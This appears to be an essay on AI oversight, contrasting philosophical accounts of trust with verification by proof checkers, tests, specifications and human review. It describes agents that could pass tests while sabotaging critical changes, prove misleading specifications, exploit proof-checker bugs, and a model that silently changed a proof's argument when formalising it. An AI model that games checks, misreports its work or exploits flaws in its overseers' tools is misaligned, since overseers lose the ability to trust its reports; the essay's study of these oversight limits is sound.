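# When Verification Cannot Replace Trust in Overseeing Capable AI Systems

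## Trust, reliance and verification

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means judging whether its output is good enough to use. The overseer may be a person, a group such as a review board, or a weaker AI system that stands in for people. Oversight is easier when the overseer could do the task itself or can at least recognise a good result. It becomes harder once the system does things the overseer cannot, because the overseer may then be unable to tell a sound result from a persuasive bad one. How far better checking can replace trust in such a system is partly a technical question and partly a question about what trust is, which philosophers have debated since the 1980s.

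Suppose a laboratory gives a large project to an AI research agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent returns a new theorem with a formal proof that a computer can check, a change to the laboratory's software, a statistical analysis of a big experiment, and advice on whether to train a more capable successor.

The theorem is the easiest of these to check. A small program can confirm line by line that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic, and nobody has to understand the proof. Engineers can run tests on the code change, but the tests cover only some of the inputs that the software will meet. A colleague can rerun the statistical analysis, get the same numbers, and still not know whether the agent was right to drop certain cases or to prefer one model to another. Almost none of the advice can be checked by running something,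 because its quality depends on what the successor would do, which the laboratory will find out only by training it. If the laboratory decides against training, it may never find out whether it chose well.

### Reliance and trust

A laboratory that puts the new code into service relies on it. Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will perform as needed, whatever one thinks of its motives, if it has any. The idea comes from the philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. To rely on something happening, one needs only to "plan on it happening", without being certain that it will.

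It is less clear how much a person can doubt someone and still rely on them. Philip Pettit (2004) holds that a person who thinks others will probably fail to perform is not relying on them at all. But *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* describes a climber who has nothing else to hold and grabs the hand of a partner whose grip the climber distrusts. The climber surely relies on the partner and, according to the paper, even acts trustingly, though without any attitude of trust. The climber grabs the hand out of necessity, and *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out that reliance responds to practical reasons of this kind while trust does not. Similarly, a deadline may give a laboratory an excellent reason to rely on its agent's analysis, but it gives the laboratory no reason to trust the agent.

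Some philosophers conclude that trust is not a form of reliance. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) treats trust as a belief about what would happen if one relied on the other party, which one can hold without relying on anybody. Most writers instead define trust as reliance that includes accepting vulnerability to the party relied on, plus a further element that they disagree about.

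Trust usually has a limited scope. A laboratory may trust its agent to prove theorems but not to give advice, just as a person may trust a neighbour with the plants but not with the children. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), describes trust as one party entrusting another with something valued, and adds that the trusted party normally receives some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple to improve it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. So has an agent that rewrites half the laboratory's software when the engineers asked for one repair.

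Baier also supplies the best-known test for telling trust from mere reliance, which is that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had only relied on his routine.

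Later writers have mostly kept Baier's word "betrayed" and dropped her milder "let down", which *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues is a mistake. If a goalkeeper trusts a defender to cover the near post and the defender misses the ball, the goalkeeper feels let down, but it would be absurd to call this betrayal. The paper argues that betrayal belongs to relationships that depend on loyalty, which trust in experts generally does not. Since a laboratory's dependence on a research agent looks more like dependence on an expert than like a friendship, "let down" is the more useful term here.

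In ordinary speech, people use "trust" even more loosely, as when they trust that the car will start or that the ice will hold. Paul Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust* calls this the predictive sense, meaning reliance plus a positive belief about the outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts it with what Faulkner elsewhere calls affective trust, in which one believes that the other party ought to prove dependable and expects them to do so for that reason. The two senses can be called thin and thick trust. Thin trust is a favourable estimate of reliability, to which thick trust adds an expectation of goodwill, commitment or responsibility that makes betrayal possible.

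### Rival accounts of what trust adds

Some accounts require only the thin kind of trust. *Theoretical Foundations of Trust* quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defines trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that another agent will perform some action. The truster forms this estimate before being able to monitor the action, or without ever being able to. On this view, trusting an agent's advice means thinking it likely enough to be sound. The view is appealing partly because evidence can raise or lower a probability, so an agent's track record (its past results on tasks whose outcomes somebody could check) bears directly on how much to trust it.

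The standard objection to risk-assessment accounts of this sort, which the philosopher Karen Jones has pressed, is that they erase the distinction between trusting a person and relying on ice to hold. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, also object that a bare number hides the structure of beliefs and goals behind it, including some theory of the other party's mind. If two agents each wrote good code 95 times in 100, but one slipped at random while the other sabotaged the five changes that mattered most, an overseer who knew only the percentages would trust them equally.

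Russell Hardin's account goes further into motives. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Hardin (2002) argues that one person trusts another because the other wants their relationship to continue and so has an interest in taking the truster's interests into account. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest. It offers no guarantee. In *Internet Capital*, Hardin (2004) says only that the trusted party has a strong interest in fulfilling the trust, and notes that nobody can keep up vast numbers of such relationships.

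Against this the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well purely because he wants to keep them near him for his sexual daydreams. His interest in the relationship makes him reliable, but if the women knew of it they would not call him trustworthy. Hardin's mechanism has another weak point where the agent's advice is concerned. A successor might replace the agent, and an adviser whose relationship with the laboratory is about to end has lost the incentive on which the account depends. (This supposes that the agent has interests at all.)

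Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance by its dependence on another's goodwill. Shoppers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poison off the shelves, and may also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed. Trust in this sense is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". This account explains why betrayal hurts, since the victim discovers that the goodwill was missing. Yet relying on goodwill seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel any warmth towards them, and Holton observed that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Jones once proposed broadening "goodwill" to include conscientiousness and the like, but later abandoned the idea because so broad a term would mean little more than having some positive motive.

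Holton held that to trust someone is to rely on them with an attitude he called the participant stance, which means treating them as responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Katherine Hawley replied that people often take that stance without trusting. For example, her partner might come to count on her cooking dinner every night and regard her as a responsible person, although she has never agreed to make dinner a matter of trust between them.

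Hawley defined trust by commitment rather than motive. To trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their motive for doing so. In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work, and someone else relies on the leftovers without trusting the colleague to provide them. If the two have come to plan their lunches together, the colleague has taken on a commitment, and the other person can reasonably expect an apology if there is no food to share.

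The account also deals well with distrust. For Hawley, to distrust someone is to believe they have a commitment but refuse to rely on them to meet it. A laboratory can therefore withhold a task from an agent because it is untried without distrusting it, just as someone can leave a colleague alone because she is busy without distrusting her. The main counterexample comes from Andrew Kirton. A sailor whose ship had sunk trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were safe in lifeboats and he was in the water. He felt betrayed when the rescuers did their duty, so he seems to have trusted them to break a commitment.

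None of these accounts has won general agreement, and an overseer can manage without a winner. The choice between thin and thick trust does make a difference to what a check can accomplish. If trust is an estimate of reliability, then every test that the agent passes is a direct reason to trust it more. If trust concerns motives or commitments, a correct theorem is only indirect evidence, because an agent with quite different aims could have proved the same theorem. (Whether an AI system can have goodwill or commitments at all is a separate dispute.)

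### Monitoring against trust

Checking and trusting seem to interfere with each other. The economist Partha Dasgupta wrote that trust matters "before one can monitor the actions" of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which quotes him, adds that past some threshold, the more one monitors and constrains people, the less one trusts them. Hardin argues that if the other party does our bidding at gunpoint, the risk of default is so small that it would be pointless to speak of trust. Similarly, someone who follows a friend's car all the way home can no longer claim to trust the friend to drive straight there. Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy.

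Ronald Reagan liked to repeat the Russian proverb "Trust, but verify". Philosophy Talk's *Trust and Mistrust* asks whether the proverb was only an ironic way of telling him to verify instead of trust, if he needed a guarantee that the Soviet Union would disarm its missiles.

Trust can coexist with checking and other safeguards. People divide a task into parts, check some of them and take the rest on trust. Parents who lend a teenager the car and buy extra insurance reduce the harm a crash would do without checking up on the teenager, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such contingency planning as compatible with trust. Similarly, a laboratory can keep a copy of its old software so that it can undo a bad change. Checking can also come before trust, as when a hospital supervises a new surgeon's early operations and then stops. *Baier's Hume* summarises Baier's view that people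 may trust too little, constantly watching and testing others, or too much, not daring to check anything for fear of giving offence.

The tension between trust and verification is sharpest when a check is complete, because the overseer is then no longer vulnerable to the agent on the point checked and has nothing left to trust it about. Most checks are partial, and their weakness is that they may not reveal why an agent behaves well. Dasgupta (1988), in *Trust as a Commodity*, treats reputation as a capital asset that people invest in because it benefits them. Dishonest people invest in it as well as honest ones, and both may behave honestly, for different motives. An agent may therefore behave well under observation for more than one reason, and its reason may affect how it behaves once the observation stops or the stakes rise.

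### Verification and what it leaves over

Verification is a procedure that lets an overseer establish that a claim or output meets a stated standard without taking its producer's word for it. For example, an overseer can verify an agent's proof by running it through a proof checker, but not by asking the agent whether it is confident in the proof, however frank the answer. In technical work, the standard is usually a specification, an exact statement of what the output must satisfy. Somebody has to write the specification, and the check cannot make up for requirements the writer left out.

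Even after an output passes every check the overseer can make, accepting it still depends on some assumptions, which we can call residual trust. For the theorem, the laboratory need only assume that the proof checker works and that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. For the code, it must also assume that the software behaves well on inputs that nobody tried. For the statistical analysis, it must trust the agent's choices about data and models. For the advice, residual trust covers nearly all the content, including the assumption that the agent did not leave out an inconvenient finding.

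These assumptions also differ in kind. Assuming that the proof checker works means relying on a tool that people can study at leisure and use on many other proofs, whereas assuming that the agent has been candid is much closer to trusting the agent. A successful proof check therefore lets the laboratory depend on a small program it understands well instead of a powerful system it understands poorly. That is a large gain, although some dependence remains.

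Residual trust also varies with the overseer. A statistician can question choices in the analysis that a manager would have to accept. The manager's position is a familiar one. Hardin observes that most people cannot fully judge the competence of their doctors and lawyers, and need them because they do not know what these professionals know. People therefore rely on third parties, such as a professional body that has tested the practitioner. With a very capable AI system, there may be no human expert who can do the testing.

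The question of whether verification can replace trust has two readings. The first is whether checks make trust unnecessary. Strictly, they never do, since even the theorem leaves something to assume, so it is more sensible to ask whether they make trust in the agent unnecessary. They very nearly do for the theorem but plainly do not for the advice. The second reading is whether checks can make trust well-founded, so that a laboratory that continues to depend on its agent has good reason to do so.

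On this second reading, a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matters. Trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party really is trustworthy. Checks supply evidence, so they could justify trust that is not well-grounded, as when an agent passes every test but would still mislead the laboratory about its successor. Baier gives two standards for how much evidence is enough, writing that reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill, "or at least the absence of good grounds" for expecting ill will or indifference. The second, weaker standard is enough for asking a stranger for directions. For advice on training a more powerful system, where an error could be damaging and hard to reverse, the stronger standard seems right, though it is much harder to meet.

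Scalable oversight methods are meant to let an overseer judge work that it could not judge unaided. In one method, AI systems argue for and against a claim in front of a weaker judge. In another, AI systems check each other's work in a chain that ends with a person. The aim is to make outputs like the analysis and the advice more like the theorem, which the overseer can check while assuming little about the system that produced it. These methods still depend on assumptions, such as that the judge can recognise the better argument and that the checkers won't all miss the same error. A method is useful when its assumptions are easier to test or defend than the assumption that the agent's advice is sound.

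## Checking an answer with proofs, tests and specifications

The research agent's theorem was easy to check because confirming an answer can take far less work than finding it. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 could divide it by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes fail, and the next, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Confirming those two factors takes only one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer still does the multiplication in a fraction of a second, while the search can occupy a cluster of machines for months. The multiplication also gives the same result whether the factors came from a careful mathematician, a lucky guess or a system that would mislead its overseer if it could.

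Computer scientists call the pair 83 and 97 a certificate, meaning extra information that comes with an answer and makes the answer quick to check. Some answers have no known short certificate. If an agent claims that a delivery route is under 500 kilometres, adding up the stages settles the matter. If it claims that no shorter route exists, nobody knows a general way to back this up briefly. An agent can likewise show an overseer a flaw it has found in some software much more easily than it can show that no flaws remain. (Interactive protocols, in which the checker questions the producer, extend a weak checker's reach, and they inspired debate between AI systems as an oversight method.)

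### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a formal proof can serve as the certificate. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, which takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer. Every line must be an axiom, a definition or something that follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, a rule permits the line "12 is even" after the lines "if 4 divides a number, the number is even" and "4 divides 12". Checking that this line fits the rule requires no understanding of numbers, so a program can do it.

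Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write such proofs. Most of Lean helps its users find proofs and write them concisely. A much smaller part, the kernel, checks each step of the finished proof. Mistakes in the larger part should do little harm, because a faulty proof still has to pass the kernel's check.

This design is the strongest case for checking an answer instead of trusting its producer. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. If he is right, an overseer can ignore the system's motives, track record and confidence.

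In 2026 this way of working reached some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof ran to 13 million lines and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof filled 129 pages and took mathematicians months to verify. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, in 17 million lines of AI-assisted code. Madhavapeddy's *Was software just always too complex for humans?* (2026) notes that this proof has since been certified correct, although no human yet understands how it works.

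The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), explains that any linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space keeps at least one line in place, and that mathematicians use such lines to break a transformation into simpler parts. For decades nobody knew whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has the ordinary notions of length and angle. This question is called the invariant subspace problem. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles it by constructing a transformation whose only invariant subspaces are the zero point and the whole space. The formal version passed several proof checkers.

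### From tests to proofs about software

An ordinary test checks whether a program gives the right result on one chosen input. A fuzz test runs the program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes, but it still covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs. An agent that can see the tests in advance could also write code that passes them and does little else.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used fuzz tests as the starting point for proofs. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes arbitrary data to a software library. For 239 of these entry points, from 123 open-source libraries, Claude proved that the compiled program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input under 64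 megabytes, including those never tested. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years.

Formal proofs are now being written on a new scale. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, and the amount of work required had kept most software projects from using formal verification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts Claude's output for the Anthropic project at a billion lines of Rocq, another language for formal proofs. That is too much for people to read, but a proof checker can check it for them.

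The guarantee is narrower than the phrase "formally verified" may suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) stresses that it applies to the specified entry points, within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The proofs don't cover the same library compiled for a phone with a different processor, because at the level they describe, that is a different program. Avoiding crashes also doesn't make a program useful. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a blank square could still satisfy the no-crash property.

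### Proving the wrong thing

Suppose a laboratory gives its agent an allowance of computing hours. The laboratory asks the agent to write the accounting software and to prove that no job can exceed the allowance. The agent defines the remaining budget as the hours allotted minus the hours used, and proves in Lean that the remaining budget is never below zero, whatever jobs anyone runs. Lean's kernel accepts the proof, and the proof is correct.

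However, the agent has declared the hours as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 30 − 50 equals 0. If the laboratory allots 30 hours and a job uses 50, the remaining budget comes out as 0, and the theorem holds even though the laboratory has overspent by 20 hours. The theorem would hold for any accounting program, including one that never checked the budget. The laboratory needed a different statement, that the hours used never exceed the hours allotted, which is false for this software.

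This can happen without dishonesty. An engineer who read the theorem in English, "the remaining budget is never negative", would probably have approved it.

Mathematicians have made the same kind of mistake without computers. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, recall Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. The formula works for a cube (8 − 12 + 6), but the total is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Euler had taken for granted that his solids were convex and had no holes, and mathematicians needed about a hundred years of counterexamples and argument to state the right definition.

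An AI system can also change the argument when it translates a written proof into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorization is (x + 1)(x − 1)². The model used the correct factorization without saying so and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem was true, but anyone who took the Lean check as a check on the original argument would have been misled.

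Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with the accompanying Lean code. One estimate in the paper bounds certain derivatives of a function using four additional derivatives of another. The corresponding estimate in the code is weaker because it needs five, and its proof is somewhat different. A mathematician who used the paper's four-derivative estimate would therefore be relying on a result that Lean's kernel had never checked. This difference is not evidence against OpenAI's theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

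Overseers can look for such gaps. After Anthropic released the invariant subspace counterexample, Go Check Yourself expanded every definition in the formal statement to see what it referred to (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The audit confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces and not merely Banach spaces, a broader class in which distances make sense but angles may not. Mathematicians had known counterexamples in Banach spaces for decades, so a slightly different definition would have yielded a valid proof of a known result. The audit also confirmed that the proof used only three standard axioms and never used "sorry", which Lean users write to mark a missing step.

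Audits of this kind are not yet routine. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45 percent of which came with some Lean code. The mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), treats such code as an important signal, but only after certain tests, which nobody has yet carried out systematically for the OpenAI papers. (OpenAI has had to retract three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.)

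How much work the audit takes depends on the subject. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and a mathematician can compare it with the original in minutes, even if the proof runs to millions of lines. A full specification of a web browser might be as long and intricate as the browser itself. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalise one of the company's software packages in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They think the bugs are real and the method is valuable, but not that the software has been shown to be correct, because the model wrote the specification as well as the proofs. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this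 conclusion, but the budget example suggests that they are right.

### Trusting the checker

A proof check also depends on the software and hardware that run it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made the classic argument for this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His argument concerns compilers, the programs that translate human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs.

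Thompson described a compiler that added a secret password to the login program whenever it compiled that program. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so he added a second trick. Whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it put both tricks into the new version. He could then delete them from the source code. Every later compiler would still contain them, but reading its source code would not reveal them.

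DeMillo and Lipton apply the argument to Lean. They write that accepting a Lean proof requires trusting the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. They also include the AI model's own reasoning, but this is a mistake as far as the theorem's truth goes, because the kernel checks the finished proof and the result does not depend on how the proof was found.

The rest of the list is fair, but engineers have ways to shorten it. David A. Wheeler's defence against Thompson's attack is to rebuild a compiler using a second, independently written compiler and compare the results bit by bit. A trap would escape only if both compilers contained it. Another approach is to prove properties of the machine code directly, so that a bug in the compiler that produced the code cannot undermine the proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip,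 2026) reports a machine-checked proof of this kind about the complete run of a Linux program on x86, a common type of processor. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries have the same advantage because they also concern compiled code.

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar had published on July 25. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the fault to a missing check in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be derived. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report.

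The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs. DeMillo and Lipton attribute this to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura, says instead that nanoda did check what the kernel missed but had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was coincidental but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, did share the kernel's flaw, because its author had carried over that part of the official design.

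The episode exposes a weakness in Kleppmann's argument, which treats an AI system's errors as noise that the checker filters out. That describes a model that hallucinates well enough, but a model that tries very many ways of getting a proof accepted may eventually find a flaw in the checker. For years, the people who used kernels wanted to prove true things and had little reason to explore the rarely used parts. DeMillo and Lipton also worry about scale, since one false theorem could corrupt thousands of other proofs that use the same library.

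Still, people can recover from a bug in a kernel by fixing it and rerunning all their old proofs. They can also use more than one kernel. Go Check Yourself ran the invariant subspace proof through three checkers, each written in a different programming language.

### Programs on paper and programs in the world

People argued about software proofs before AI systems began writing them. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, published in 1979 by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it in their own work. The paper said that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody will read them, and that without readers there is little reason to trust them. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of verification, dismissed the paper as "a political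 pamphlet from the middle ages".

A good proof checker addresses much of the 1979 argument because it can check a billion tedious lines without becoming less accurate. In their 2026 paper, DeMillo and Lipton reply that a machine-checked proof still conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified, and doesn't provide the understanding that mathematicians value in proofs. This is a serious objection if the aim is to advance mathematics, but a laboratory deciding whether to run some code may only want to know whether the proof was verified.

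Their older point is stronger for specifications. The critics who read Euler's proof looked for faulty steps, but they also asked what he meant by a solid and eventually changed the definition. A kernel cannot do this for the laboratory's budget software, because it has nothing to compare the formal statement with.

James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof about a program shows what follows from axioms that describe an abstract machine. Whether a physical computer behaves like that machine is an empirical question, which observation can never settle with the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that nobody can prove that a program will work when it runs on a real computer.

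A group of verification researchers responded with an angry letter denying that anyone in the field held the view Fetzer attacked. John Dobson and Brian Randell were milder, and suggested that specialists understood the limits of their work but that its public image was exaggerated. The logician Jon Barwise saw the dispute as an example of a general feature of applied mathematics, in which proofs are about a model and somebody must judge separately how well the model fits reality.

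Fetzer was right about the logic, but his conclusion is less damaging than it sounds. An engineer's calculations for a bridge also describe idealised steel, yet people rely on the bridge. How far a model can be relied on depends on how well it has been tested and whether anything might make the real system behave differently. In 2014, for example, researchers showed that a program could change data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory so fast that electrical interference flipped some bits. A proof that assumed memory keeps its contents would have been valid but would have given no protection against this attack. Attackers look for such mismatches between the model and the real system, and a very capable AI system might find them too.

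### Rice's theorem

Some limits would remain even if every specification were right and every computer worked as designed. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on checking a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever deletes a backup, as opposed to its text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which is easy to check. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has the property.

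The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that delete backups. They could then take any program Q and write a new program that runs Q in a sealed-off area where it can do no damage, then deletes the backup if Q stops. The new program deletes the backup exactly when Q stops, so they could use the detector to determine whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible.

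The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove that one particular program never deletes a backup. If the program contains no instruction that could delete or overwrite a file, the proof may be very short. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that results about the difficulty of finding proofs likewise concern a problem with infinitely many instances. They do not imply that any given theorem is out of reach, and AI systems have since proved a good many that people had failed to prove for decades.

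*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) overlooks this distinction. It uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can certify the safety of every sufficiently powerful AI system, or tell in all cases whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Both results are sound, but they do not support the paper's further conclusion that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety.

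An agent might rewrite its own planning code every night but have access to the laboratory's files only through a small, fixed program that cannot delete backups. The engineers can prove once that the backups will survive however the planner changes, provided that the planner cannot alter or bypass the fixed program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify a single fixed system and discusses barriers of this sort, but says they sacrifice generality. Here the agent loses the ability to delete backups, a loss that matters little to the laboratory. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any supervisor able to audit a general AI system must be just as general. That may be true of judging everything such a system does, but a proof kernel checks proofs from far more capable systems.

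### A limit on accurate and trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no AI system can be accurate and trusted and also have human-level reasoning, as they define these terms. The systems they consider either answer a question or say "don't know". A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, however often it abstains. A group of people trust it if they assume that it is accurate, whether the assumption comes from a proof, from testing or from both. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

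To prove it, they construct a problem that defeats the system. Call the system A, and let its task be to determine whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they always stop eventually. In the simplest case A itself always stops and always gives the same answer to the same question. The troublesome program, G, has access to its own code and works as follows:

1. Run A on the code of G.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", go into an endless loop.
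3. If A outputs anything else, stop.

Suppose A outputs "well-behaved". Then G loops forever, so the answer is false and A is not accurate. An accurate A must therefore give some other output, in which case G stops and so is well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would then be false too, so A can only abstain. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G is well-behaved. They have solved a problem that A can never solve, so A lacks human-level reasoning.

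The full proof drops the assumption that A always stops and never varies its answers. The program G now takes two inputs, another program P and a written record of a supposed run of A on P, so it doesn't need to run A itself. If the record is genuine and ends with A approving P, G runs P on the same two inputs and puts "Not" in front of whatever P outputs. Otherwise G stops. Suppose A could ever approve G. Given its own code and the record of that approval, G would have to output its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. Since every possible run of A leaves a record, the proof also covers systems that answer partly at random.

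The people in the theorem can solve the problem because they assume that A is accurate and because G does not consult them. A second AI system that assumed the first was accurate could solve it in the same way, so the theorem does not prove that people have an insight that machines lack. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew a conclusion of that kind from Kurt Gödel's work on unprovable statements, but Panigrahy and Sharan expressly do not. One could also build a program that asks a human expert whether it will stop and then does the opposite. She could not answer correctly, though colleagues who trusted her could work out what would happen.

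The theorem also shows how a proof can depend on residual trust. The proof that G stops assumes that A is accurate. If people believe this because A has passed many tests, their conclusion about G is only as secure as those tests, however rigorous the other steps are. Someone who doubts A cannot complete the proof. One might therefore object that these people have only a conditional proof, and that failing to match it does not make a system worse at reasoning than humans.

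Some obvious ways round the result do not work. If engineers teach A the answer for G, they create a new system, and the same recipe produces another program that defeats it. Limiting everything to a fixed running time does not help much either. For any time limit, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that the program will not stop within the limit, yet an accurate A must abstain unless A runs for almost the whole of that time. They extend the argument to other behaviour, such as whether a program ever enters one of a list of harmful states, provided A does not enter those states itself.

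### What remains possible

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is a worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The programs that defeat such a system are built around the system itself. Ordinary software rarely is, although Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that this may become less far-fetched as AI systems call one another more often. The laboratory needs to know only whether the code change in front of it is sound, so a proof about that change would be enough, even if no system can judge every possible program.

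The laboratory can also ask for code that is easy to verify. Some programming languages allow only loops with a fixed limit, so every program written in them is certain to stop. These languages cannot express every program, but they can express plenty of useful software. Anthropic's proofs involve a similar trade, since they cover only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size.

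An overseer can also let a checker answer "don't know", which allows it to be accurate despite Rice's theorem, and then refuse to run any code that comes without a proof. In the 1990s George Necula developed a version of this idea called proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it is safe, and the recipient only has to check the proof. This will block some harmless programs. How many depends on the kind of work and on how good the producer is at finding proofs, and can't be estimated from the impossibility theorems. The number matters because a checker that always answered "don't know" would be useless even though it was never wrong.

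The theorem also uses a very demanding notion of trust, which assumes that a system never makes a false claim about anything in its domain. This is far more than the thin trust people place in doctors or bridges. The difficulty remains even when the notion is weakened a little. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that answer with probabilities, and require only that each probability be within 0.25 of the true one. Such a system, if it always stops, must still abstain on some program that provably has at least a 99 percent chance of stopping. But the theorem does not rule out a much more modest kind of trust, in which an overseer relies on a system for one class of tasks and accepts that it will sometimes be wrong. The overseer can then use statistics and test samples to judge whether the error rate is tolerable.

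A proof checker cannot verify the advice on training a successor until somebody can define the successor's harmful states. Even the theorem about harmful behaviour assumes that somebody has defined them in advance, and the laboratory has no such definition for a system it has not yet built.

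## People as checkers of AI work

Suppose the agent left 40 cases out of its statistical analysis, citing "sensor faults". A proof checker can't determine whether that was reasonable, so a statistician has to judge. She reads the analysis and notices that the 40 cases would all shift the result in the same direction. She checks the sensor logs and asks the agent why it kept other cases with similar readings. She reruns the analysis with the 40 cases included, then decides whether to accept the work.

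Only the first of these steps depends mainly on what the reviewer already knew. She can go beyond her own expertise by looking things up and questioning the system, and most hopes for human review of very capable systems depend on how far this can take her.

### Time for each decision

Two engineers have 30 hours a week between them to review an AI agent's code changes. If the agent submits 90 changes a week, they can spend 20 minutes on each. If it submits 900, they have two minutes. They can still approve or reject every change, so the process looks the same from outside, but they will miss flaws that take between two and 20 minutes to find, which they would have caught at the lower volume.

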